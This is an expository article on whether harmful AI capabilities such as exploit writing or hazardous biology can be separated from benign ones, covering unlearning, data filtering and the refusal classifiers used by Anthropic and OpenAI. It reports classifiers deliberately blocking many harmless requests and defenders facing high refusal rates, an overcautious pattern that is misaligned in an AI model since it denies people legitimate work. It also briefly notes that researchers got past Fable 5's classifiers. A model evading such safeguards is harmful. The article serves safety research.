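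| Passages tested | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 9.3 points |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 3.6 points |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 2.9 points |

In all six combinations of two models and three methods, average damage was greatest on the forget set and smallest on other topics. Two of the three methods, with ratios on the forget set between 1.05 and 1.65, did much less damage everywhere than the third.

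A loss of accuracy on nearby passages is not always evidence of entanglement. Accuracy fell 3.6 points on passages about the same topic, but it also fell 2.9 points on passages about unrelated topics. About four-fifths of the same-topic loss was therefore general damage from gradient ascent, and only the remaining 0.7 points might be related to the topic.

Su and colleagues could also predict much of the damage before unlearning anything. For gradient ascent on Llama, their best predictor accounted for 82% of the variation in damage on topics it had not been trained on, and 71% on a final topic they had set aside. The most useful inputs were comparisons between the two sets of text, such as how close they were in meaning. A developer could use these predictions to spot a risky forget set, but they don't reveal the cause of the damage, because passages that are close in meaning also tend to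 share facts, vocabulary and features.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured distance more finely in *RippleBench*. They extracted 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions, found up to 1,000 of the closest Wikipedia articles for each, and had an AI model write questions about them. They used the resulting 352,961 questions to test eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. All eight did the most damage near the target. Accuracy recovered smoothly with distance under one method, ELM, but stayed low at every distance under two others, TAR and GradDiff. An earlier evaluation of the same unlearned models had reported minimal losses on MMLU.

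They then tried ELM on three more families of models and RMU on one of them. Each method produced nearly the same curve on every model it was tried on, so Rinberg and colleagues concluded that the pattern of damage depends mostly on the method. This comparison covers only two of the eight methods, but the differences between methods on a single model also support the conclusion. If one method damages distant topics and another removes as much of the target without damaging them, then removing the target doesn't require that damage.

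### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

Distance between topics is not much help when the harmful and harmless requests are about the same thing, as with exploits and patches. Kale and Harris (2026) built their test, *ConceptGuard*, for such cases. It has 2,583 pairs of questions and answers covering 68 concepts, of which cybersecurity is the most common. Each pair contains a harmful and a harmless use of one concept. They fine-tuned models on both halves and then tried to unlearn the harmful half. An AI judge scored the answers for harmfulness and helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the difference between the two averages is the separation score. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

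| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Both halves, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Both halves, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed most of the harmful answers but also most of the helpfulness, even though this version also trained on the harmless half to preserve it. The model in the last row, which never saw the harmful answers, gave the most helpful harmless ones, so the harmless answers did not depend on learning the harmful ones. Without this comparison, the loss of helpfulness might suggest that the two uses were badly entangled. Unlearning must have fallen short because of the methods, or because of how the model stored the two halves when it learned them together.

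This control is weaker than it looks. The harmful answers came from GPT-3.5, an older model, and the harmless ones from GPT-5, so a model could partly tell them apart by style. All the models also still had whatever they learned about these concepts in pretraining, so the experiment removed a recently learned habit of giving certain answers more than it removed knowledge.

Kale and Harris found that which concepts a model separated best depended more on the model than on the method. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of four methods on a small Qwen model, and among the three worst for all four on Llama. This doesn't contradict *RippleBench*, which averaged over hundreds of topics. In both studies, the choice of method affected the overall damage.

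Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to prevent side effects by protecting the directions that harmless requests use. The columns of a matrix $V$ hold the main directions of the model's activations on harmless questions from *ConceptGuard*. If $\Delta W$ is the change to a layer's weights $W$ that unlearning would make, the new weights are

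$$W' = W + \Delta W\,(I - VV^{T}).$$

The factor in brackets deletes any part of an activation that lies along the protected directions. For an activation $h$ entirely along those directions, the second term is zero, so $W'h = Wh$ and the layer's output stays the same. In the layers that Ronchetti changed, the directions that accounted for 95% of the harmless activations took up about 8% of the available dimensions, which seemed to leave plenty of room to unlearn in the rest.

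The paper's main test of harmless ability counted any answer that was not a refusal as a pass, even if it was wrong. With the main version of the method, all four models scored at least 99.8% on this test. Granite, a model with 3 billion parameters, still scored 99.8% after unlearning, but its MMLU score fell from 52.4% to 32.3% and its WMDP cybersecurity score fell from 38.4% to 28.1%. Measured from the 25% that guessing would score, Granite lost 73% of its general knowledge and 77% of the targeted knowledge, so the unlearning was hardly selective.

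The other three models kept most of their general knowledge, but also the targeted knowledge. Qwen's WMDP score fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, although it complied with far fewer harmful requests. Ronchetti acknowledges that the method suppressed harmful answers without erasing the facts behind them.

### Harmless questions in the forget set

Even a perfect method will cause side effects if the developer gives it the wrong target. While testing an unlearning method in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) checked whether 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions tested dangerous knowledge, and judged that 20 did not. One of the 20 asked which command changes a file's permissions.

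A model that lost only dangerous knowledge would guess on the other 108 questions and still know the answers to many of these 20. Their model started with an accuracy of 58% on the whole test. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions, its score after perfect removal would be

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 30\%.$$

If it knew all 20 answers, it would score about 37%. The harmless questions tend to be basic, so the right target is probably in between. A method that brings the score down to 25% has therefore removed some ordinary computing knowledge, which counts as success on the benchmark. The same calculation for Zephyr, which started at 43.1%, gives a floor of about 28%. Turani and colleagues' 26.47% and RMU's 28.20% are both near or below that floor, so part of what looks like thorough removal may be lost harmless knowledge.

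With only 128 questions, the true share of harmless ones could easily be anywhere from 10% to 23%. The auditors also had a stake in the result, because their own method stopped at 37%, the top of the range they considered ideal. But knowledge of file permissions is hard to call dangerous.

Label errors can make two separable abilities look entangled. Suppose a model's knowledge of attacks had nothing to do with its knowledge of file permissions. If the forget set mistakenly included text about file permissions along with text about attacks, unlearning would still make the model worse at running a computer, and its developer might conclude that attacks and system administration can't be separated. Dangerous passages in the retain set could lead to a similar mistake, because training would preserve the model's knowledge of them. The harmful ability would then seem impossible to remove without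 damaging the model's knowledge of the retained material.

### Finding the cause of a side effect

A loss of harmless ability after unlearning therefore has at least four possible explanations. Each predicts a different result in some further experiment:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The harmless ability depends on what the method removed | Train a comparable model without the forget set | The new model is also weak at the harmless ability |
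| The two abilities use overlapping features | Retrain briefly on part of the harmless subject and test on the rest | The harmless ability returns and the harmful one does not |
| The method is blunt | Use it to remove an unrelated subject to the same extent | The harmless ability falls by about as much |
| The forget set includes harmless material | Have experts relabel it without seeing the results, then repeat the unlearning | The loss shrinks |

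The first experiment is the most informative but also takes the most computation, because it requires training a new model. *ConceptGuard* was able to run it because the training was only a short fine-tuning. The second experiment works because a small adjustment can sometimes repair damage from interference. If the two uses depend on a single ability, restoring the harmless use should also bring back the harmful one. Su and colleagues in effect ran the third experiment when they tested each topic after unlearning the other nine.

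Several explanations can be true at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's patching score falls by 12 points after it unlearns exploits. If unlearning chemistry to the same extent lowers the score by 5 points, a blunt method explains about 5 of the 12. If relabelling the forget set reduces the loss by another 3, a shared ability or overlapping features can explain only the remaining 4 or so. The causes may not add up so neatly in practice, but a developer who reported all 12 points as entanglement would greatly overstate it. RMU's drop of nearly 10 points in virology has not been divided up like this, so any of the four explanations could account for it.

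### When the harmful ability returns

The opposite mistake is to conclude that two abilities are separable because unlearning produced no side effects. If the harmful ability is still in the model, the experiment has not measured how removing it would affect the other ability.

The method of Turani and colleagues is a clear case because it only redirects activations while the model runs and never changes the weights. They state that the forgotten content stays in the model, and anyone with the weights could run the original. The low WMDP score and small side effects are those of a guarded system, like Harding and Sharadin's model with a filter.

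Methods that do change the weights may change them too little for the unlearning to survive compression. Companies often compress a model before releasing it by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) analyzed a model with 8 billion weights. They calculated that if a method spreads its changes over all the weights and mostly preserves what the model is meant to retain, it can change a typical weight by only about 0.000002. The levels are at least 0.0008 apart, so most weights round to the same value as before unlearning.

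When the researchers compressed the unlearned models, those that had really forgotten material recovered some of it. They report modest recoveries of about 3 to 7 percentage points, but cite earlier work that found recovery of up to 83%. Rounding the weights probably doesn't undo all the forgetting, because unlearning can still move a weight across the boundary between two levels if it started close to it. The effects of other methods survived compression, but at standard settings those methods had lowered the forget-set score by only 1.6 points on average. When the researchers applied them more strongly to Llama, WMDP scores fell to about chance, and MMLU scores fell to or near it. The mild side effects at standard settings therefore didn't show how much damage removing more would do.

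Sadhu and colleagues designed their own method to avoid this problem. It changes about 3% of the weights and enlarges each small change until it reaches the next level. In Llama, compression then lowered the WMDP biology score by a further 4 points instead of raising it, and MMLU stayed within 3 points of the original. However, unlearning may survive compression but not retraining, or the reverse.

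Retraining is usually the harder test. Kale and Harris cite work showing that fine-tuning can largely undo RMU. But a retraining test is informative only if unlearning caused a substantial loss. Ronchetti reports that Qwen did not regain its harmful knowledge during 100 steps of fine-tuning, while a version without the protected directions recovered half of its loss within 30 steps. But unlearning had lowered the first model's WMDP score by only about 1 point, or some 24 questions out of 1,987. That drop is about the size of the sampling error, so the test can't show that the removal was durable.

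The ability can also survive in answers that a benchmark marks as wrong. In the open-ended test by Lee and colleagues, the RMU model answered 91% of the WMDP biology questions incorrectly and refused almost none. Three AI judges then checked each response for usable hazardous detail, and a response counted as hazardous if at least one judge found any. On the 142 questions whose correct answers were hazardous by this measure, 39% of the RMU model's responses still contained such detail, compared with 89% of the original model's. RMU reduced hazardous responses considerably, but proportionally less than it reduced correct answers, which fell from 42.7% to 8.4%.

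These results affect where a method belongs on the trade-off curve. Evaluators should measure the harmful score after both compression and retraining, and check wrong answers for harmful content. If retraining undoes most of a method's effect, as it did for the unlearned model in the GRAM experiments, the method belongs near the left-hand end of the curve. At that end, there would be almost no side effects even if the two abilities being compared were really one ability described in two ways.

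## Does learning harmless material bring the harmful capability with it?

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the harmful ability. A developer can instead leave the harmful material out of the training data and see how much of the ability the model acquires anyway. If a model can learn to write exploits from ordinary programming alone, leaving exploits out of its training data will not prevent it from learning to write them.

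### Measuring transfer in both directions

Transfer from A to B is the gain in B from training on A, compared with equal training on unrelated material. The comparison is needed because almost any extra training can change a score, for instance by making the model more familiar with the format of a test. If $s_B(X)$ is the model's score on B after training on X, and U is the unrelated material, then

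$$T_{A\to B} = s_B(A) - s_B(U).$$

Dividing this by the gain from training on B itself, $s_B(B) - s_B(U)$, shows how much of that gain the model gets without training on B. In the invented example below, three copies of one model each receive the same amount of training.

| Training material | Score on finding flaws | Score on exploiting flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Tax law | 42 | 21 |
| Finding flaws | 62 | 33 |
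| Exploiting flaws | 45 | 41 |

Training on finding flaws adds 12 points to the exploiting score, or 60% of the 20 points that direct training adds. Training on exploiting adds only 3 points to the finding score, or 15% of the gain from training on finding directly. This difference suggests that finding flaws is more likely a prerequisite for exploiting them than the same ability. If the transfer had been 60% in both directions, a shared ability would be the more natural explanation, so someone who measured only the first direction could draw the wrong conclusion.

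Strong transfer in both directions doesn't prove that two capabilities are identical. Learning Spanish makes Portuguese easier and vice versa, yet many people speak only one of them. Training on patches might improve exploits through a shared skill, such as reading code, while exploits also require something else that a developer could remove. One-way transfer doesn't prove that one capability is a prerequisite for the other either, since the material on finding flaws may just have been more varied. And a real prerequisite can show no transfer if the model had already mastered it before the experiment.

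Data filtering, which means removing chosen material before pretraining, applies the same idea to a model's whole education. Researchers train two models from scratch, one on everything and one with the harmful material replaced by other text. The part of the ability that survives is

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{filtered}} - s_{\text{chance}}}{s_{\text{unfiltered}} - s_{\text{chance}}}.$$

If $R$ is close to 0, the other text taught the model almost nothing about the missing subject, and if it is close to 1, the other text taught it nearly everything the test measures. Comparing the two models' scores on harmless subjects shows whether the harmful material helped with those subjects.

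### Language models trained without hazardous biology

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Their weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a second program reviewed the flagged documents and put some back.

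They tested the models on biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. Because models can often guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question from the wording of the options, they removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly when given only the options. They also ran a version that presents each option separately and takes the one the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Chance is 25% in both versions.

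| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

On the multiple-choice version, $R$ was 58% for the strong filter and 50% for the weak one, so about half of the ability seems to have come from harmless text. When the models could not see the options, $R$ was zero for the strong filter and 16% for the weak one. This version probably better measures what the models knew, because a model that can compare options may rule out the wrong ones without knowing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra practice on multiple-choice questions, and both gained about 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' low multiple-choice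 scores.

The hazardous material contributed little to general knowledge. This is more impressive because the filter was crude. On a test set that included ordinary web documents, only 44% of the documents the word list flagged were about the target subject. However, the claim that filtering did no apparent damage covers only subjects outside biology.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied more closely related subjects in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained what they call a medium-sized model. It scored 30.8% on WMDP, compared with 33.7% without filtering, and did not score significantly lower on chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. $R$ is 67%, but the unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance, so there was little capability to remove. They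 also tried stricter and looser filters, and found that overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed harmless chemistry and biology. Filtering therefore removed harmful knowledge with little loss of harmless knowledge at first, but with more loss as it became stricter, as in the entangled column of the trade-off table.

### How much retraining brought the knowledge back

If the filtered models lacked the knowledge, they should take longer to learn it than a model takes to recover suppressed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on papers about the missing subject for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, and the filtered models still scored below the original unfiltered one. A model whose knowledge they had suppressed after training returned to its old level after a small part of that retraining. Retraining on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo much of the suppression,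 but in the filtered models there was no measurable transfer from this general text to the missing knowledge.

In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model. The strictly filtered model, also trained without articles on medicine, chemistry or the environment, needed 92 million. Training on these neighbouring subjects therefore reduced the amount of biology needed by only 7 million tokens.

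*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), however, argues that missing information may not be the only reason the Deep Ignorance models recover slowly, because the state of a model's weights also affects how fast it learns.

### Fragments that a filter misses

Some apparent transfer may come from harmful material that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned basic French from occasional quotations in its English training documents. A filter that keeps or rejects whole documents would leave fragments like these in place.

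Rathi and Radford therefore compared filtering documents with filtering individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the results by compute ratio, as in the GRAM experiments. On medical text, the largest model had a ratio of about one-thirtieth with document filtering and less than one seven-thousandth with token filtering.

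That difference suggests that much of the document-filtered model's medical ability came from medical passages in documents about other things. Anyone who had seen only that model would have overestimated the transfer from harmless text. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. For the same loss in biology, token filtering consistently removed more medical ability than document filtering did. Rathi and Radford do not claim that token filtering removes all transfer. They note that some text improves a model's medical ability without containing any medical knowledge.

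### Protein models trained without viruses

The most complete measurement in both directions comes from protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and these models learn to fill in hidden letters. Developers of biological models already leave some viruses out of the training data as a precaution. The genome model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), and the open version of the protein model ESM3 without many viral proteins. But nobody outside the development team knows how Evo 2 would have performed with the missing data, so its results can't show how much capability transferred from the data that remained.

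In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match.

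| Improvement from the smallest model to the largest | Trained on everything | Trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on viral proteins | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Correlation on other proteins | +0.232 | +0.231 |

Larger models therefore got about 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins without training on any (uncertainty range 13% to 60%). On other proteins, they improved just as much without the viral data as with it. The transfer looks one-way, from general knowledge of proteins to viral proteins.

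However, viral proteins and their close relatives made up less than 5% of the collection, so the models had about twenty times as much other material. A small addition to a large body of data may make no visible difference, even if a model would learn a lot from it alone. Researchers would have to train on equal amounts of each kind of data to show that the asymmetry is real.

Transfer also depended on the kind of prediction. In the two largest models, filtering harmed predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of viral protein stability. Stability may depend more on rules that apply to all proteins. There was little transfer even between groups of viruses. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the damage stayed mostly within those families.

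They also gave a filtered model further training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two shrank by only roughly a fifth, from about 0.116 when neither had the training to 0.091 when both did.

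Given the missing viral data, even the largest model regained nearly all its lost performance for under $80 of computing time. Larger models cost more to restore, but the capability was still far from permanently removed. Since public databases hold most of the relevant proteins, Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the models or to the data.

### How a missing ability can return without retraining on it

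A model may be able to infer a missing fact from scattered evidence. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5 to state the distances between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no single example was enough to identify the place. Afterwards the model could often say that the place was Paris, and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning.

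The same study trained models on pairs of numbers, such as 19 and 6, and found that the models could sometimes state the rule connecting them (divide by 3 and round down). GPT-4 was better at this kind of inference than GPT-3.5, but results were unreliable, especially for small models and complicated patterns. In the Paris test, the model already knew about Paris and only had to work out what the new name referred to. Reconstructing a whole missing subject would be much harder, because the model would also lack most of the knowledge it needed to connect.

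A model can infer a missing fact more easily when the facts it retains logically imply it. If a model has forgotten who someone's grandmother is but knows the person's mother and the mother's mother, it can work out the answer. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls such removal superficial, and uses "deep unlearning" only for removal that leaves the model with no facts that imply the missing one. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) criticises common benchmarks for overlooking this possibility. Deep removal can increase side effects, since the supporting facts it removes may be harmless and useful.

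A user or a search tool can also supply the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter article on the same work, reports that a filtered model did little better than chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when both were given it. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a passage and use it. But this is a weak test of dangerous ability, since the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract.

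### The objection that able models will work it out again

A more fundamental objection is that a capable enough model can work out the missing material by general reasoning. On this view, filtering only delays a harmful ability, and the delay gets shorter as models improve.

The evidence on scale seems to point the other way. In the experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues, larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size, as they did in the GRAM experiments. The extra capacity helped models more when they had the data. But the largest protein model trained without viruses was still better at viral proteins than the smallest one, and the risk of misuse depends on what a model can do, not on how it compares with an unfiltered model.

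These experiments also provide little evidence about reasoning. The largest of the models had 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train theirs to hold a conversation or carry out long tasks. They tested the models' knowledge by having them answer immediately. None of these studies tested a model that can reason for hours, run programs and check its own results, and such a model might recover much more.

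Roland and colleagues argue that filtering is still worthwhile even when a model can read a large amount of permitted material and derive the rest. The derivation takes extra computation, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can watch what it reads and intervene. The second reason doesn't apply once the weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues add that if the information is easy to find by searching, a person could look it up without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is less convincing when the information is easy to find but hard to understand.

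A model also can't recover some facts by reasoning alone. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how surprising descriptions of 2,344 historical events were to models trained only on text from before a chosen date. Surprise rose around the cutoff date and stayed higher for later events. A cleverer model would probably predict some trends better, but it could not deduce the date of a battle from earlier newspapers. Much of experimental biology is similar, because a result may depend on details that someone had to measure.

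### Whether facts and skills transfer differently

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. They use this to explain why other researchers had less success preventing toxic language by removing toxic text. A model can't work out a laboratory measurement from ordinary facts the way it can put together an insult from ordinary words.

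Skills probably lie somewhere in between. Someone who knows the facts may still need practice to apply them, and practice on one task can improve another. The experiments loosely fit this idea. With the options hidden, the language models kept 0% to 16% of their ability to recall hazardous facts, while the protein models got 36% of the usual improvement in a skill. But the models and measures were so different that the comparison is only suggestive.

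Facts and skills also help to produce each other. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a model read that a fictional chatbot speaks German, and then answered in German when addressed as that chatbot. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites the reverse, where models trained to behave in a certain way could describe the behaviour. In the German case, one new fact was enough to produce the behaviour only because the model already spoke German. Likewise, a model with strong general skills may lack only a few of the facts it needs for a harmful ability. Supplying them would then restore the ability quickly, even though the model had never practised it.

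Exploit writing seems harder to filter out than hazardous biology because it relies so heavily on general programming and reasoning. A model with a copy of a program can also test a guess by running the program, while testing a guess about a virus requires a laboratory. Re-deriving a filtered capability is therefore a more serious possibility in computer security than in biology.

Opus 5 seems to fit this, because it became good at finding security flaws without deliberate training on security tasks. But its pretraining data may still have included many discussions of such flaws and how attackers used them. The model's ability could have come from general skill, from that text, or from both. Only a comparable model trained without the text could show how much each contributed.

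## Does refusing harmful requests require separate capabilities?

Pruning, unlearning and data filtering are meant to change what a model can do. The developers of the leading commercial models rely more on refusals, where the model keeps an ability but doesn't use it for some requests. Refusals can therefore work even if the harmful ability and the useful one are identical, as long as the developer can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

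### Requests, capabilities and users

People who argue about refusals often confuse three claims, each of which matters to a different safeguard: that harmful requests look different from benign ones, that answering the two kinds of request takes separate capabilities, and that malicious users look different from legitimate ones.

| Safeguard | What the developer has to tell apart | What happens if it can't |
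|---|---|---|
| Refusal training or a safety classifier | Harmful and benign requests | The system refuses legitimate work or helps with harmful work |
| Removing an ability from the weights | Harmful and benign capabilities | The benign ability suffers too |
| Vetted access | Malicious and legitimate users | Attackers get access or defenders don't |

Two requests can rely on the same ability and still be easy to tell apart. Translating a recipe and translating a ransom note take the same knowledge of French, so nobody could remove one skill and keep the other. But a clerk at a translation agency can easily recognize the ransom note and refuse to translate it.

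Requests worded almost identically can also require separate abilities. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests for a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that a reported flaw is real. For some flaws, crashing the program is enough, but for others the smallest possible demonstration is already a working attack. Crashing a program and taking control of it may well be separate abilities, and the scores of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are slight evidence that they are.

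Sometimes a legitimate request and a harmful one differ only in who sends them. A company may hire testers to break into its own network, and they need the same help as a criminal would. Anthropic writes that context separates the legitimate case from the harmful one in such work: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Suppose 1,000 people send the same request for an exploit, and 990 of them are defenders. A classifier that sees only the text must block all 1,000 requests or none, however well its developers train it.

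A classifier can detect harmful requests even if the model's abilities are not separate. Anthropic says that in Opus 5, a small detector called a probe reads the model's activations to screen all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model for a closer look. The probe works if the activations carry information about what the user wants, even if the model uses the same weights for attack and defence. Saha and colleagues found that a network can carry information it does not depend on.

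### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 as one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests on Fable 5 with its classifiers set to block requests outright, and the model made no progress. The tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers, so the results apply to users who ask openly. The company planned another version for selected biologists, with the biology safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on. It can offer all these versions without knowing whether the model's biology and hacking skills have anything in common internally.

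Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers sort requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, offer attackers far more than they offer defenders.
- High-risk dual uses include exploit development and penetration testing, which means breaking into a system to test its defences. Anthropic blocks these until it has better ways of limiting access to people it trusts.
- Low-risk dual uses tend towards defence. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
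- Benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws.

These categories describe uses and their likely consequences, and only partly match skills. The clearest example is the rule on finding flaws, which divides one activity by difficulty. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could also find, but not flaws that usually only top experts can find. The dividing line therefore moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

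The classifiers also block many requests that Anthropic considers harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A request has to look very clearly safe to be allowed, so that fewer harmful ones get through. In June, outside researchers got past the classifiers and had Fable 5 identify several flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws. The company still trained a new classifier to block the behaviour, and accepted that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

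### The biology blocks

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. At Fable 5's launch, the company diverted most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. One reason was a test in which Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. It outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. Gene therapies use the kind of virus in the test, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

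Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that a narrower classifier cut biology-related fallbacks, meaning switches to a weaker model, by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. After the change, Fable 5 could interpret laboratory results and help doctors with clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, now to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

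Anthropic had become better at telling requests apart, and it announced no change to the model's abilities. The size of the reduction also suggests that Anthropic was willing to answer most of the biology requests Fable 5 initially turned away. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no error rate.

The remaining cases are hard because people with good and bad intentions can describe much the same work, and better training may not remove that difficulty. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

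The rules also depend on how capable the model is. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the newer Opus 5.5 passes dual-use requests in virology to Opus 5, which has looser safeguards in biology because Opus 5 is less capable of long research projects. A user can therefore get an answer from the weaker model that the stronger one would not give.

### Source code and compiled programs

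Opus 5 has the same cybersecurity classifier as Fable 5, except that Anthropic lets Opus 5 search for flaws in source code, "to help our coding customers develop more secure code". Anthropic still blocks such searches in compiled programs. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene roughly 85% less often than Fable 5's, which is unrelated to the 85% figure for biology.

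This line could match a difference in skill. Compiling a program usually strips out the names and comments that programmers wrote, so a model has to work out what the code does before it can judge whether the code is safe. A model might be good at finding flaws in source code but poor at finding them in compiled programs. Researchers could test this by giving it the same flaws in both forms.

But Anthropic says it based the restrictions on who the likely users are, and it relaxes them for organisations it has verified. It also lists reverse engineering of malware, which usually means reading compiled code, as a benign use of Fable 5. To withhold the skill of reading compiled code, the company would have to block that use too.

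The line is a reasonable but rough guide to intentions. People usually have the source code of programs they wrote, while an outsider attacking a commercial product often has only the compiled version. But anyone can download the source code of open-source software such as Firefox, and defenders often need to check purchased programs whose source code they have never seen.

By the end of 2026, Anthropic's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones was limiting which models it could release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a 30 November essay by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". A classifier that is good enough for one model may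 not be good enough for a more capable one. If each harmful request that gets through can do ten times as much damage, the classifier must let through only a tenth as many to keep the expected damage the same.

### Vetted access and restricted outputs

OpenAI has relied more on distinguishing between users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it began offering verified defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defensive work that refuses fewer legitimate security requests. The model can analyse compiled programs without their source code, which Anthropic associated with attackers and Opus 5 blocks by default.

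*OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the scheme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. At the time, only about 40 organisations were getting access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a successor. By August, the company was offering GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders through a two-tier programme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

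A larger scheme helps more defenders but is harder to keep secure. To use invented numbers, if each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of misusing its access or letting someone steal it, the chance of at least one such incident in a year is about 4% with 40 members and about 98% with 4,000. A company can close the accounts it catches, but it can't count on vetting to ensure that every user in a scheme of that size is honest.

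In August, Anthropic added a way to restrict what users receive instead of what they ask. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only specific results, such as a security alert or a suggested patch. Users cannot instruct the model directly, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. This restriction could work even if patching and exploiting were the same capability. It reduces the risk but does not eliminate it because, as Anthropic points out, attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a patch.

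### What a poorly drawn line costs

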